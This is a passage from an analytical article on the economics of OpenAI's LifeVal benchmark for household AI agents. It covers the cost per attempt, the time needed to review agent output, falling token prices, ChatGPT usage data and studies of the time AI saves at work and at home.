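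Some risks can't be converted into minutes. Parents wouldn't accept even a small chance of hiring an unsafe nanny in exchange for a free evening, so they will call the references and check the first-aid certificates however good the model is. Better models therefore won't reduce review time for childcare below the time these checks take.

Mistakes are easier to catch in shopping. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* found that models from late 2025 were prone to inventing key information such as prices. That is a serious fault in a shopping assistant, but before paying, a customer can check the price on the shop's page in less than a minute. The assistant still saves time if comparing twenty dishwashers would have taken an hour.

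### What an attempt costs

OpenAI published estimates of what LifeVal costs to run, along with the scores. Park extracted the figures from a chart that shows each model at low, medium, high and xhigh reasoning effort, with a maximum setting for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra only. At maximum effort, the two models score almost the same (82.6% and 82.5%), but GPT-5.6 costs an estimated $9.65 per attempt and Astra $20.04. At equal effort, Astra costs between 1.9 and 2.4 times as much as GPT-5.6. These estimates use the prices developers pay for the models through OpenAI's API.

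Astra may work faster than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's chart also estimates the waiting time per attempt, but the company's clearest speed comparison comes from another test, OSWorld 2.0, where it puts Sol at roughly 75 minutes per task and Astra at 40. The difference matters to someone watching the screen, but hardly at all to a parent who hands over the résumés before going to bed.

OpenAI promises that Astra is faster than the user, but its evidence is a 1.9-fold speed-up over GPT-5.6 Sol, not over a person, on a web-browsing test. The promise may well be true of the agent's running time, which is a small part of the time a person spends on the job, as GDPval's 90-fold figure shows.

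To judge roughly whether a household would pay these prices, we can divide the yearly values behind OpenAI's $1.7 trillion estimate by the cost of an attempt at maximum effort, which gives the number of attempts that money would buy.

| Category | Stated value per person per year | Attempts with GPT-5.6 | Attempts with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household activities and services | $1,812 | 188 | 90 |
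| Caring for and helping others | $1,289 | 134 | 64 |
| Consumer purchases | $267 | 28 | 13 |
| Government services and civic obligations | $159 | 16 | 8 |

Eight attempts a year are probably enough for government paperwork, but 13 are too few for many people's shopping. These sums are for a perfect assistant, so a real one should be worth less.

In the nanny example, if Astra saves the parent 85 minutes for $20.04, each hour saved costs about $14. With GPT-5.6 it would cost about $7, if its shortlists were equally good. Many parents would pay that, but fewer would pay the same total for a task that takes almost as long to check as to do, because it would save them little time.

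OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age*, published a week after GPT-5.6, similarly recommends that businesses divide the full cost of the work by the number of tasks that met the required standard. This is a good rule, and it makes LifeVal's costs look higher. If half of Astra's attempts are good enough to use, each usable one costs about $40, excluding the cost of checking.

Prices have fallen since OpenAI drew the chart. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, down from $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. The programmer Simon Willison points out that repeated input, which the model can read from a cache, has become cheaper still, and long agent sessions reuse a lot of it. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra for ordinary input and output, so an attempt that cost $20 with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $4 with GPT-6.2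 Sol if it used the same number of tokens.

Newer models don't necessarily use the same number of tokens, though. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built price indices from more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. Over 2025 and 2026, the price of a given model fell by about 10% a year. The price of a given level of quality roughly halved each year, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more and more tokens per task. The quality-adjusted estimate is quite sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu excluded those flagged for contamination, the models stayed in almost the same order, but the estimated rate of decline changed by 0.49 log points a year, a large change from the original estimate of 0.73. The price per task is what matters to a household. Newsroom America's report that GPT-6.2 Sol beats GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal at a much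 lower cost suggests that this price may be falling again, at least for errands.

Most people who use ChatGPT pay a flat fee or nothing. OpenAI's Plus subscription cost $20 a month when it launched in 2023, the same as a single LifeVal attempt by Astra at maximum effort at API prices. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but it could hardly offer several such attempts a week for that fee. An ordinary subscriber may therefore get a model that thinks for less time than the one in the chart, in which case the published score would overstate the performance they get.

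### What people ask ChatGPT for

In September 2025 Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, published *How People Use ChatGPT*. The study used automated classifiers to sort about a million conversations from consumer accounts. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. This supports OpenAI's decision to build a test of how useful AI is in private life, since GDPval covers only work, which is the smaller part of what people do with ChatGPT.

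The same study gives less support to LifeVal's emphasis on action. In about half of all messages, users asked for information or advice. In another 40%, they asked ChatGPT to produce something, but this was often writing, and many of the writing requests were to edit or translate text they already had.

That could reflect what ChatGPT could do at the time. The data ends in the middle of 2025, when OpenAI was only beginning to offer agents that could use a browser, and people don't ask a chatbot to book things if it can't. This is a fair reason not to choose LifeVal's tasks from usage data, but it leaves a survey as the main evidence that people want AI to complete whole errands. OpenAI has now offered capable agents for months, so it could measure how often users hand over a whole errand and how often they redo it afterwards.

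### Time saved in practice

The best evidence on time saved comes from paid work, and it fits the GDPval formula quite well.

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with it. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading and cleaning up the rest. They were also already very fast at this work, so even good suggestions didn't save them much time. In the formula's terms, the win rate was too low to make up for the time spent on review.

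The programmers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. Before the trial they had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. This is a serious problem for any study that asks people how much time they save.

METR's result comes from a small, unusual group of programmers using early 2025 tools. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, returning programmers seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. METR considered the new data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. They presumably kept the tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, so the true gain was probably larger.

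Other studies found gains where checking is easy. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers who received AI-suggested replies during customer chats. The workers resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and beginners improved the most. A support worker can read a suggested reply in seconds and ignore it if it is wrong, so the suggestions are useful even if only a modest share are right. Office workers at 66 firms who used an AI assistant spent about two hours less on email each week, according to a trial led by researchers at Microsoft, which sells the assistant.

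The savings look smaller across whole occupations. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, and the researchers found no clear effect on pay or hours. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so current tools may save a good deal more. But the 3% is self-reported, and METR's study of programmers shows that people can be wrong even about whether they saved time or lost it.

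There is much less evidence about private life. Michael Blank, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang studied the browsing records of American households and found that those that took up generative AI then spent more of their online time on leisure, while their time on productive sites hardly changed. One reading is that AI made online chores more efficient and people spent the time they saved on leisure. This is encouraging, but browsing records don't show whether people made better decisions, such as which kindergarten to choose, and the data comes mostly from chatbots that gave advice rather than agents that complete errands.

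There seems to be no published randomised study of agents doing the kind of task that LifeVal contains. We lack the numbers used in the nanny example: how long people take without help, how carefully they check, how often they start again, and how much time and money they lose through mistakes. LifeVal's task writers could supply the first, since each has done the task several times. Measuring the others would require a trial. Researchers could recruit several hundred parents who are about to look for childcare, randomly give half of them an agent, and log everyone's hours instead of asking for estimates. They would have to follow up after six months, because a family needs about that long to find out whether it hired the right person.
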